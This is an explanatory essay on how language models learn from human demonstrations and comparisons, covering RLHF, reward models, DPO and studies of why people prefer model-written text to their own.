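# Gaps between what annotators produce and what they reward

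## Two ways of teaching a model what people want

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions well. To give it that tendency, developers pay or ask people, called annotators, to do one of two jobs. In a demonstration, an annotator writes a good answer for the model to imitate. In a comparison, an annotator reads several of the model's answers and says which is best. (A rating instead scores each answer separately.) Developers treat both demonstrations and comparisons as evidence of what people want, but the two often disagree in a consistent direction because people reward texts unlike the ones they write. Anyone who hopes to infer human values from such data has to decide how to interpret this disagreement.

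### One prompt from start to finish

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3, is one of the best-documented cases. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as annotators and drew most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers. One sample prompt was "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career".

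In the first step an annotator guesses what the user wanted and writes an answer, perhaps five short lines. Call the prompt x and the answer y, and let π(y|x) stand for the probability that the model would produce exactly that answer. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss

−log π(y|x)

The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so this loss is a sum with one term per token. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that it gave a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The loss in this procedure, called supervised fine-tuning, does not measure quality. The model is therefore trained to imitate dull demonstrations in the same way as brilliant ones, and it learns the annotators' writing habits along with their answers.

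InstructGPT's training set contained 12,725 prompts with demonstrations. Of these, 11,295 came from annotators, and the researchers sometimes built several training examples from a single annotator's instruction. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens on annotators' prompts and 88 on customers' prompts.

In the second step the annotator writes nothing. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to the career prompt and the annotator ranks them. Say that answer A lists five bare ideas, that answer B adds a sentence of explanation to each, and that the annotator puts B first. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict such choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r(x, y). The link between these numbers and people's choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that the machine-learning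 researcher Nathan Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes as the backbone of reward modelling:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)) = e^r(x, B) / (e^r(x, B) + e^r(x, A))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), a curve that turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives B a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Training lowers the loss

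−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

which is 0.31 if the reward model already has B ahead by 1, and 1.31 if it has B behind by 1.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scale so that the annotators' demonstrations scored 0 on average. This convention does not measure how much people like human writing, because the annotators compared only model outputs. The comparisons covered 33,207 training prompts with four to nine answers each. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the set contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before accounting for ties.

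The third step needs no annotator. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Together with the collection of comparisons, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The quantity that training tries to raise is the average of

r(x, y) − λ log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

where π_SFT is the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. (Ouyang and colleagues write β for λ.) The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose the model has become 20 times as likely as before to give a certain answer to the career prompt. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with λ at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 from its reward, and the change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores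 the answer at least that much higher than the alternatives.

The penalty exists because the reward model only roughly predicts what its annotators prefer. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices of the annotators who had supplied their training data, and 69.6 per cent of the choices of other annotators. A model optimised too strongly against such a reward model produces answers that score well but that people dislike, a failure known as over-optimisation.

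Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and they ranked models trained with RLHF above models that had only imitated demonstrations. Annotators who had supplied no training data gave the same ranking, so the models had not merely fitted the tastes of a few individuals. The ranking is weaker evidence that comparisons convey more of what people want than demonstrations do, because the evaluation also used comparisons, which gives an advantage to models trained to win them.

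Many later developers leave out the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself, replacing the reward with λ log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], where π_ref is the starting model. Both methods use the same human input, a record of which answer somebody preferred.

### How much human work still enters training

People now write far fewer of the answers that models imitate. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) reports that carefully crafted human answers drove the first stage of early training, and judges that synthetic answers have since largely replaced them. Stronger models produce better answers than most human writers can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) lists 939,344 examples in the open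 data mixture Tülu 3, of which 9,500, about 1%, come from No Robots, a dataset that Lambert and others at the company Hugging Face commissioned from human writers.

Human judging has persisted better, though its extent is hard to establish. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documentation of six model families from five companies. Early projects collected 50,000 to 200,000 comparisons and some later ones collected millions, but by 2025 most of the data came from models in the families that disclosed its make-up. The latest OpenAI and Anthropic documents in the survey did not explain whether or how human-collected data was used in training. Lambert also describes the balance between human and AI comparisons in the newest models as unknown, but notes that leading laboratories still guard their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. He adds that much paid human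 effort now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do.

Published projects collect human judgments at quite different scales. For *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), annotators labelled 150,000 examples, mostly by ranking three model outputs. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) relied on 16 experts with at least a master's degree, who compared long research reports in pairs. At least three experts judged each pair, and a majority vote decided the label.

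Price explains a good part of the shift. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put a human comparison at about $1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents, then trained three small open models on the data each budget would buy. At budgets up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data in every case. At $13,000, human comparisons beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models on helpfulness and for none on summarisation. A language model judged the results, and it may share biases with the one that labelled the synthetic pairs. The researchers checked its judgements against those of two team members on 50 comparisons per task, and it agreed with each of them roughly as often as they agreed with each other.

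For supervised fine-tuning, Banerjee and colleagues used the preferred answer from each pair, a common practice that departs from the step's original meaning. The loss is still −log π(y|x), but the model is imitating text that people chose but, in many datasets, did not write. This gives the developer no independent evidence from what people write. Any quirk in how people judge affects training twice, through the answers the model copies and through the comparisons that follow.

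### Writing, judging and stating a principle

A third way to tell a developer what one wants is to state general principles, such as "answers should be factual" or "keep it short". Developers now use such principles in training. Chalkidis describes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, a list of principles that a model uses to generate feedback in place of annotators. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, the publisher's outline of a chapter in Lambert's book, describes rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model uses to score answers during reinforcement learning.

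The same person can seem to want different things when writing an answer, choosing between answers, and stating a principle. Given the career prompt, an annotator might write five bare lines, then prefer the answer with explanations, and then say in a survey that a good assistant is concise. To write an answer, the annotator has to come up with the text, but to judge answers they only have to recognise something they like among those on offer. Stating a principle doesn't commit them to an opinion about any particular text.

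The usual vocabulary obscures this distinction. Economists infer revealed preferences from people's choices and take stated preferences from their reports. AI researchers have borrowed both terms without agreeing on what each one covers. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns a model to the "stated preferences" of their annotators and researchers, which took the form of judgments on outputs. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) call much the same kind of judgment a revealed preference. In the dataset they analysed, 1,396 people first reported how much seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them in an AI model, and then rated 29,347 responses. The paper treats the survey answers as stated preferences and the ratings as revealed ones. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people either described their preferences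 to an AI agent or let it observe their choices in decisions about risk, and "revealed" refers to the choices.

A rating can reasonably be called either a revealed or a stated preference, depending on what it is compared with. It looks like behaviour next to a survey answer, but like an opinion next to a text that the person took the trouble to write. A finding that "stated and revealed preferences diverge" therefore means little unless the reader knows which two acts the researchers compared.

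### A systematic gap and random error

The gap between what annotators produce and what they reward is a systematic difference, beyond random error. For example, an annotator might write answers that average 80 words, then judge ten pairs, each with one answer of about 80 words and one of about 150, and pick the longer answer seven times.

Writing answers and choosing between them both involve random error. The annotator writes 60 words on a tired afternoon and 105 on a good morning, and sometimes clicks the wrong button. These errors cancel out over many answers and choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how standard reward modelling relies on this by treating disagreement among annotators as noise around a fixed preference, which enough labels will average away. More labels do not remove a systematic difference. If the annotator leans towards longer answers,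 a thousand more pairs will only give a more exact measure of that tendency, and the reward model will learn it.

Picking the longer answer in seven out of ten comparisons is weak evidence that an annotator prefers longer answers. Someone with no view about length, choosing at random, would pick the longer answer seven or more times in about 17 per cent of such sessions. They would pick it 70 or more times out of 100 only about once in 25,000 sessions. Carelessness could not explain 70 out of 100 either, because clicking at random on some pairs would move an annotator who prefers short answers no further than an even split. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a steady 70 per cent corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.85 for the longer answer.

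So a hundred pairs could establish that the gap exists. It is harder to tell whether it reflects the person valuing different things as a writer and as a reader, and several more ordinary explanations should be ruled out first.

The prompts used for demonstrations may differ from those used for comparisons. In the InstructGPT data, 89 per cent of the training prompts with demonstrations came from annotators, while 80 per cent of the prompts with comparisons came from customers. Demonstrations on customers' prompts were on average more than twice as long as those on annotators' prompts, so comparing the average demonstration with the average preferred output would partly measure the difference in prompts. The instructions may also differ, even between two rounds of judging by the same people. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness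 and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

If the 150-word answers also contain more correct information, the annotator may be choosing them for that information despite their length. Only pairs with the same content but different lengths could separate the two explanations. The annotator can also rank only the answers offered. Lambert points out that every answer in a comparison can be wrong and one will still be preferred. The invented annotator never saw an 80-word answer of their own, and might have picked it over both.

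Annotators may also have had no settled preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often make up a view on the spot, or answer without having one. They propose checking whether a person gives the same judgment on another day, under an equivalent wording and with the options in a different order. In the invented case, this would mean repeating some pairs a week later and swapping left and right. Such checks can matter a great deal on contested questions. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from data on harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Some of that shift may come from changing whose views count, since the people removed may also have held different opinions. The researchers acknowledge that consistency checks can also miss problems. A person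 who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every repeat test while answering a different question from the one the developer asked.

Finally, writing takes more time and skill than judging. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine, and that judging a task does not require being good at it. The invented annotator may stop at 80 words because the next prompt is waiting or because they have run out of ideas. If the same person would write 150 words with a free hour and more knowledge of careers, then their writing and their judgments reflect the same preference, and the text they wrote is shorter because they lacked time or knowledge.

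## How often people prefer another text to the one they wrote

Researchers usually express the gap as a preference rate, which is how often readers pick a model-written text over a human-written one for the same prompt. A rate above 50 per cent means that readers preferred the model's texts overall. It is good evidence of the gap only if the writers and the judges are comparable, and in many studies they are different people with different aims. The evidence can be stronger when both groups get similar instructions, and strongest when each writer chooses between a model's text and their own.

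### Judging summaries that somebody else wrote

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. The researchers used 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They trained some models only to imitate these summaries, and trained others further with RLHF, using comparisons from paid annotators. Annotators preferred the summaries from the smaller RLHF model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to the posters' own 61 per cent of the time. They preferred those from an imitation model ten times its size 43 per cent of the time.

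Length could explain some of this result, because the RLHF models had learned to write longer summaries, which have room for more of the story. Stiennon and colleagues therefore fitted an equation to the annotators' choices that amounts to the Bradley–Terry formula with an extra term for length:

log-odds of preferring A to B = s_A − s_B + c log(length of A / length of B)

Here s_A and s_B are scores for the two sources of summaries, and c measures how much annotators favour extra length. When two summaries are equally long, the last term is zero, so the scores alone give a length-controlled preference rate. This rate was about five points lower than the raw rate. For the larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, it was about 65 per cent, down from about 70. In log-odds that is a drop from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounted for roughly a quarter of the model's lead over the Reddit summaries.

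The rest of the lead may reflect better summaries. On a seven-point scale, annotators gave full marks to 45 per cent of the larger model's summaries and to 23 per cent of the posters'. But the posters were also writing for readers who could see the full post, whereas the researchers told annotators to imagine a reader who could see only the summary.

A second test, on news articles, showed how much a summary's purpose can affect its rating. The human-written summaries were "highlights" taken from news sites. Annotators rated them 5.54 out of 7 on average, and rated the first three sentences of the same articles 6.23. The opening sentences were 50 per cent longer, but they still scored slightly higher after adjusting for length, at 5.68. The researchers examined 20 cases in which annotators had strongly preferred the opening sentences. The highlights left out a key point in 13 of these cases,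 and contained information that was not in the article in 10. Journalists often write highlights for readers who have already seen the headline, but the annotators did not have it.

Annotators' edits agreed well with other annotators' preferences when both groups started from the same text and had the same goal. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve existing summaries with minimal edits, and other annotators preferred the edited version 84 per cent of the time. They preferred it about 89 per cent of the time when the edit lengthened the summary and 76 per cent when it shortened it, so editors and judges still differed somewhat over length.

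The Reddit figures therefore have several possible explanations. The models may have written better summaries, the posters may have written theirs hastily, and annotators may have wanted something the posters weren't trying to provide. The researchers spent thousands of annotator hours on comparisons and could not afford to collect an equally careful set of demonstrations, so we don't know how well an imitation model would have done if the annotators had written its examples. The figures also describe moderately trained models, since annotators' preference fell again when the researchers optimised harder against an earlier reward model.

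Whether readers prefer a language model's text to a human's, and how strongly, depends on the kind of text. In a small preliminary test for *AI-AI Bias* (2024), research assistants chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 28 per cent of the time and its abstracts of scientific papers 60 per cent of the time. Readers in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had improved, mainly because they found them clearer and more exciting. But they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases, and they disagreed over which version seemed more trustworthy and authentic.

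### Giving writers and judges similar instructions

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) came closer to a fair comparison in *WebGPT*. They trained GPT-3 models to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors used the same browser to write about 6,000 demonstrations with references, and they also made about 21,500 comparisons of model answers. The instructions for both jobs called for relevant, coherent answers with trustworthy support. The best system was trained to imitate the demonstrations. It produced 64 answers to each new question, and a reward model picked one.

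Annotators preferred this system's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56 per cent of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The figure was 69 per cent against the highest-voted answers from Reddit. Reddit users wrote those answers for a different audience and often with little effort, so the smaller lead over demonstrators fits the idea that a mismatch of aims inflates preference rates. But for the Reddit test the researchers also hired new judges, gave them much shorter instructions and removed the references from the model's answers.

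The natural benchmark for 56 per cent is what a perfect imitator would score. Suppose that for every question a model gives each possible answer exactly as often as the demonstrators do. Draw one answer from the model and one from a demonstrator, and show them to a judge who does not know which is which. Both answers come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing, and the judge must favour each side equally often:

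P(model preferred) = P(demonstrator preferred) = (1 − P(tie)) / 2

If ties count as half, the model scores 50 per cent whatever the judge prefers. Even a judge who always picked the longer answer would favour neither side, because the model and the demonstrators would write the longer one equally often.

Nakano and colleagues therefore saw the 56 per cent as a sign that human feedback was essential. They added that imitation alone might still pass 50 per cent if the model were less noisy than the people it imitated. *Transcendence* (2024) explains how this could happen. Suppose an expert gives a random answer with probability ρ and the best answer otherwise. With five possible answers and ρ = 0.25, the expert gives the best one 80 per cent of the time and each of the other four 5 per cent. A model trained on this expert learns those probabilities. Its developers can then lower the sampling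 temperature τ, a setting that raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 0.5 the probabilities are squared, so the best answer has a weight of 0.64, against 0.01 for the other four combined, and the model gives it about 98 per cent of the time.

The model now makes fewer mistakes than the expert, although it has learned nothing about what judges reward. If judges always prefer the best answer to any other and are otherwise evenly split, the model's preference rate is

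50% + ½ (98% − 80%) = 59%

So random slips by writers could produce a figure larger than WebGPT's without any difference between what people write and what they like. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that low-temperature sampling can correct such slips only if the experts' errors are uncorrelated. Sampling this way amounts to taking the most common answer in a crowd, so it removes mistakes that each writer makes separately but keeps the habits that most writers share. If most demonstrators write too briefly, a low-temperature imitator will be too brief more consistently than they are.

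In WebGPT's case, imitation alone would probably have won less than half of its comparisons with the demonstrators. Annotators preferred the system that chose among 64 answers to plain imitation 68 per cent of the time, and to the demonstrators 56 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates correspond to leads of 0.75 and 0.24. If leads add up from one test to another, plain imitation would trail the demonstrators by about 0.51 and win only 37 per cent of comparisons with them. Selection by the reward model therefore seems to have made the difference. It could have favoured answers that appeal to readers in ways the demonstrators neglected, or it could have discarded answers with ordinary flaws. The system had 64 attempts, while a demonstrator submitted one answer after about 15 minutes of work.

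WebGPT narrows the possible explanations for this preference. The writers and judges had similar criteria, and hourly pay removed one reason to rush. The preference could still plausibly reflect better answers, fewer random slips, or differences between the people who wrote and the people who judged.

### Disagreement among annotators

Differences of taste can push a preference rate above 50 per cent even if every individual writes exactly the kind of answer they like to read. Suppose 84 people in 100 like full answers and 16 like brief ones. Two people chosen at random would then agree 73 per cent of the time, which is the rate of agreement that Nakano and colleagues measured among their annotators. Now let everyone write to their own taste, and let a model always write full answers. In 84 per cent of comparisons the human answer is also full, and each side wins half. In the other 16 per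 cent the human answer is brief, and the judge prefers the model's answer with probability 0.84:

0.84 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.55

The model in the example scores about 55 per cent, close to WebGPT's result, by matching the majority's taste every time, even though nobody rewards a text unlike the one they would write. The example is deliberately extreme, because it treats all disagreement as a single stable difference in taste, but it shows that a lead of a few points is weak evidence about the gap between what any one person writes and what they reward.

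*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The researchers then classified the causes of disagreement in samples from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per pair. Differences over how much detail to give appeared in 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed, appeared in 14 and 24 per cent respectively. Many of the other disagreements came from vague prompts, where each answer met a reasonable reading of the request.

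Some disagreement between people may come from individuals being inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. When their first preference had been slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29. In this small sample, people agreed with their own past choices no more often than different annotators agreed with each other on another task, where Stiennon and colleagues found 72 to 73 per cent agreement. To the extent that disagreement comes from random inconsistency, the 55 per cent in the invented example is too high, because a random choice gives neither side an advantage. However, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent judgments in two datasets leaned in a particular direction, so inconsistency is not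 always random.

A small group of annotators makes the problem worse because a few people's tastes can dominate. Five contractors supplied about half of WebGPT's data. Asking each writer to judge their own text removes differences between people.

### Writers choosing between their own text and a model's

For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 1,501 British adults in mid-2025, in a sample representative of the population in age, gender and race. They gave each participant three political propositions from a pool of 100. For each proposition, the participant rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A version of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own paragraph on the participant's behalf, based on the rating, the list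 of reasons or the full paragraph. The participant edited this paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then said which of the two paragraphs they preferred for explaining their opinion to someone.

This produced 4,503 choices. Writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph in 2,835 of them, or 63.0 per cent, and their own in 708, or 15.7 per cent. They rated the two equally in the rest. Counting ties as half, as in the WebGPT evaluation, would raise the AI paragraph's share to 74 per cent. The preference held for all three models and all three kinds of input, including cases where the model had only reworked the writer's paragraph. Writers edited the AI text 23 per cent of the time, and most of those edits were small.

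When asked why, 52.1 per cent of the writers who had chosen the AI text said that it reflected their opinion better than their own words had. Röttger and colleagues also recruited 10,017 other people, who rated the paragraphs without knowing about the AI. On 100-point scales, these readers found the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and thought their writers were 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their politics. Although many writers had said that the AI text reflected their opinions better, AI assistance made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate on the traits, such as confidence, that the researchers could compare with writers' self-reports.

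In separate questions, the writers rated how far they would accept various effects of AI assistance, from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement). They welcomed seeming clearer (80.8 on average) but objected to seeming more extreme (35.0). Röttger and colleagues describe a tension between stated preferences and observed behaviour. The stated preferences here are answers about AI assistance in general, while the behaviour is a choice between two particular paragraphs.

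Writers may have preferred the AI text because they did not know how AI tends to change writing. The researchers tested this with 669 new writers. Some groups saw a warning, before editing and again before choosing, that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, or both. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1 per cent of AI paragraphs and strictly preferred 57.8 per cent of them, and the groups that saw warnings did not differ significantly. This is evidence against simple ignorance of the risk, but writers could still have misjudged their own case, since the warning described a general tendency and did not show them how readers would see their particular paragraph.

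A third experiment, with 769 writers, tried to correct the AI text itself. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the added extremity. The researchers then trained two reward models on the earlier readers' ratings. One predicted how extreme readers would find an AI paragraph, and the other used the writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme readers would find the writer's own paragraph. The system generated several AI paragraphs and chose the one whose predicted extremity best matched the writer's, penalising paragraphs more for being too extreme than for being too mild. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4 (54.6 per cent). It also lowered the share of cases in which writers strictly preferred the AI text from 58.9 to 48.8 per cent.

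The correction also removed about 27 per cent of the AI text's gains in apparent confidence and clarity, and about 17 per cent of its gain in apparent knowledge. Paragraphs that struck readers as more extreme usually also struck them as more confident and clearer. A writer may therefore sincerely dislike the added extremity and still accept it as part of a paragraph that is better in other ways, so the choice does not show that writers secretly wanted to sound extreme. The choice may even serve the writer's purpose. In a later experiment, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than unaided ones did. The advantage was concentrated in the paragraphs that had most changed how the writer came across, and was not significant where the AI had changed little.

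Because each writer judged their own work, differences between people cannot explain the 63 per cent. Random error is also unlikely to explain such a lopsided result, although individual writers surely made mistakes that a model could fix. Saved effort matters less than usual, since the writers had finished their own paragraphs before choosing. It could still have affected the earlier stages, because people answering an online study may write just enough to meet the minimum and not bother to edit. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writers might check more carefully when more is at stake, but their main results held when they left out topics that writers felt unsure, uninformed or indifferent about.

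Quality is the explanation that holds up best. Many writers may have preferred the other text because it was a clearer and fuller version of their own argument, which would mean that their paragraphs didn't fully express what they wanted to say. AI assistance changed readers' impressions most where the writer's own paragraph was weak. It raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for writers who had seemed among the least confident, and by 2.6 points for those who had already seemed confident.

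The procedure may also have favoured the AI text, because that text got a round of editing that the writer's own paragraph did not, and because writers knew which paragraph was the AI's. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers of research abstracts strongly preferred versions edited by a language model, but only when they were told how each abstract had been written. Those readers were judging other people's work, so knowing the source could affect people differently when they compare a model's text with their own.

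The low rate of editing fits how people describe working with AI suggestions. Participants interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (2026) mostly accepted suggestions that broadly agreed with them, and some accepted text because it did not contradict what they were going to write. Credible, well-formed prose also swayed them. A writer who accepts text for these reasons will approve many paragraphs they would never have written.

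### Editing a draft towards one's own style

Many people writing political paragraphs may care more about the argument than about sounding like themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people on writing tasks where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. Each participant chose six tasks, which the researchers randomly divided into two sets. Participants wrote one set alone. For the other, they listed the details to include, received a draft from an OpenAI model, and spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

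The researchers measured style with a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same author tend to get similar lists. By this measure, the edits moved the drafts towards the participants' unaided writing, raising the average similarity by a little over half a standard deviation (an effect size of 0.55). The edited texts also moved closer to the participant's own style than to other participants' styles, so people were adding something of their own, not just making the drafts sound more human. Some switched to British spelling or added religious language, and one replaced "assistance" with "help".

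After editing, the drafts were still much closer to the language model's style than to the participant's unaided writing, with a difference of 1.43 standard deviations. Yet participants rated the edited texts as just as representative of their personal style as the texts they had written alone.

Part of this mismatch may come from the measure. It compared each edited text with the participant's writing on other tasks, and a person may write vows and apologies differently. It may also pick up features that people do not regard as part of their style. Its scores correlated only weakly (0.24) with participants' own ratings. Participants also invented the details, and no real recipient would read the results, so they had less reason to be particular than someone writing real vows.

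When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 participants chose editing a draft, 20 chose writing alone and 3 chose using the model's text unedited. Saving effort is a more plausible reason for the preference here than in the political study, because participants were choosing between ways of working rather than between two finished texts. Participants had found writing alone somewhat more demanding and time-consuming. Those who preferred to write alone gave more weight to the drafts' lack of originality and less to efficiency.

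People can also be satisfied with a text while recognising that it is less their own. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants who relied heavily on a language model rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than unaided writers rated theirs, but were about as satisfied with the result. These participants chose how heavily to use the model, so they may have cared less about voice from the start. Their ratings still show that satisfaction and a sense of having expressed oneself can differ, and asking people only which text they prefer doesn't measure the two separately.

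## Judging work one could not have produced

Annotators who prefer a model's answer to their own may simply be choosing better work. If so, the gap is mostly one of skill, because people can recognise good writing that they cannot produce. Their demonstrations and comparisons would then reflect the same values, but their limited ability would make only the demonstrations worse.

Researchers made this argument before they applied it to chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. A person would struggle to control every joint of a robot whose body is very unlike a human's, but can easily see whether it has done a backflip. Contractors compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds each and usually picked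 the better one within five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train behaviours such as the backflip.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made the observation an explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. A demonstrator has to know which of many actions will bring about a good result, while a judge looks only at the result and leaves the training algorithm to find the actions. They noted an exception for yes-or-no questions, where an answer takes one word but checking it means working it out oneself. They expected the assumption to hold again if the user also asked for an explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than writing one.

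In *Llama 2*, Meta's report on a family of open models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) applied the argument to writing. They trained a model on 27,540 demonstrations, then informally compared its answers with 180 written by people. The model's answers were often competitive, so the team shifted its effort to collecting comparisons between answers, eventually gathering over 1.4 million. They reasoned that annotators vary widely in how well they write, so a model that imitates them learns their worst answers along with their best and cannot outperform the most skilled annotators. Annotators arguably vary less when they compare two answers, and they can judge work beyond their own ability, just as people who are not artists can criticise art.

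### Filtering, selecting and judging above one's own level

This reasoning combines three claims that could be true or false separately: judging removes bad outputs, it selects good ones from many attempts, and it stays reliable when the work is better than the judge could produce.

Removing bad outputs is the easiest task for a judge. If the quality of drafts is normally distributed, discarding the worst tenth raises the average by about 0.2 standard deviations and leaves the best drafts unchanged. People seem well suited to this task. Touvron and colleagues' helpfulness reward model predicted annotators' choices 81 per cent of the time when the annotators had called one answer "significantly better", but only 55 per cent of the time when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Annotators also agreed with each other more when the answers were clearly different. Comparisons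 are therefore more reliable for rejecting a bad answer than for choosing between two good ones.

Selecting from many attempts can bring larger gains. Let q be a draft's quality and s the judge's score for it, both in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If both are normally distributed, a draft with score s has an average quality of ρs. The highest of n scores averages some value m_n, so the average quality of the chosen draft is

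ρ × m_n

| Drafts to choose from | Gain with a perfect judge (ρ = 1) | Gain with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |

A judge with ρ = 0.5 picks the better of two random drafts two-thirds of the time. This judge gains about as much from choosing among 16 drafts as a perfect judge would from choosing among three.

These gains do not require anyone to judge above their own level. A draft 1.77 standard deviations above a writer's average is better than about 96 per cent of that writer's drafts, but the writer would occasionally produce one as good. If a model imitated an annotator perfectly and a perfect judge picked the best of 16 drafts it wrote, that draft would beat a single new draft by the annotator 16 times in 17, or 94 per cent of the time, although the model writes no better than the annotator on average. Such selection may explain some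 of WebGPT's 56 per cent preference rate, since WebGPT chose among 64 answers.

Touvron and colleagues plotted the same effect for Llama 2. As they drew more samples per prompt, up to 100, the highest reward kept rising while the median stayed flat. But the plot shows the reward model's scores, so the gain in actual quality depends on how well those scores track it.

When selection is repeated, annotators eventually have to judge work above their own level. The Llama 2 team trained the model on its highest-scoring answers, sampled new answers from the improved model, and selected again. If this continues, almost every draft will eventually be better than anything the annotators could write. Further gains then depend on ρ among those drafts, which may be much lower than among ordinary ones. If ρ falls to zero, further selection achieves nothing. If it falls to −0.2 because judges favour convincing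 mistakes, picking the top-scoring draft of 16 lowers quality by 0.35 standard deviations on average, and choosing from more drafts lowers it further.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, which takes many trials to solve but is trivial to check. He adds that a team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while checking that the site works takes little time.

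John Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objects that such examples come from a biased selection. People often base the intuition that checking is easier than producing on P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the conjecture implies that some of those solutions are hard to find. It therefore supports the intuition only for problems that are already easy to check, which is a much weaker claim. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone who can program can do this in a minute, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop.

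The counterexample works because the producer chooses which program to write, while the checker must check whatever program they are given. Annotators face a similar difference. Someone writing career advice can keep to things they know, but someone judging a model's advice has to assess every statistic and job title the model included. Wei's website also seems harder to check for security. A visitor can see in minutes that the pages load, but an expert must rule out every possible attack to confirm that the site is secure.

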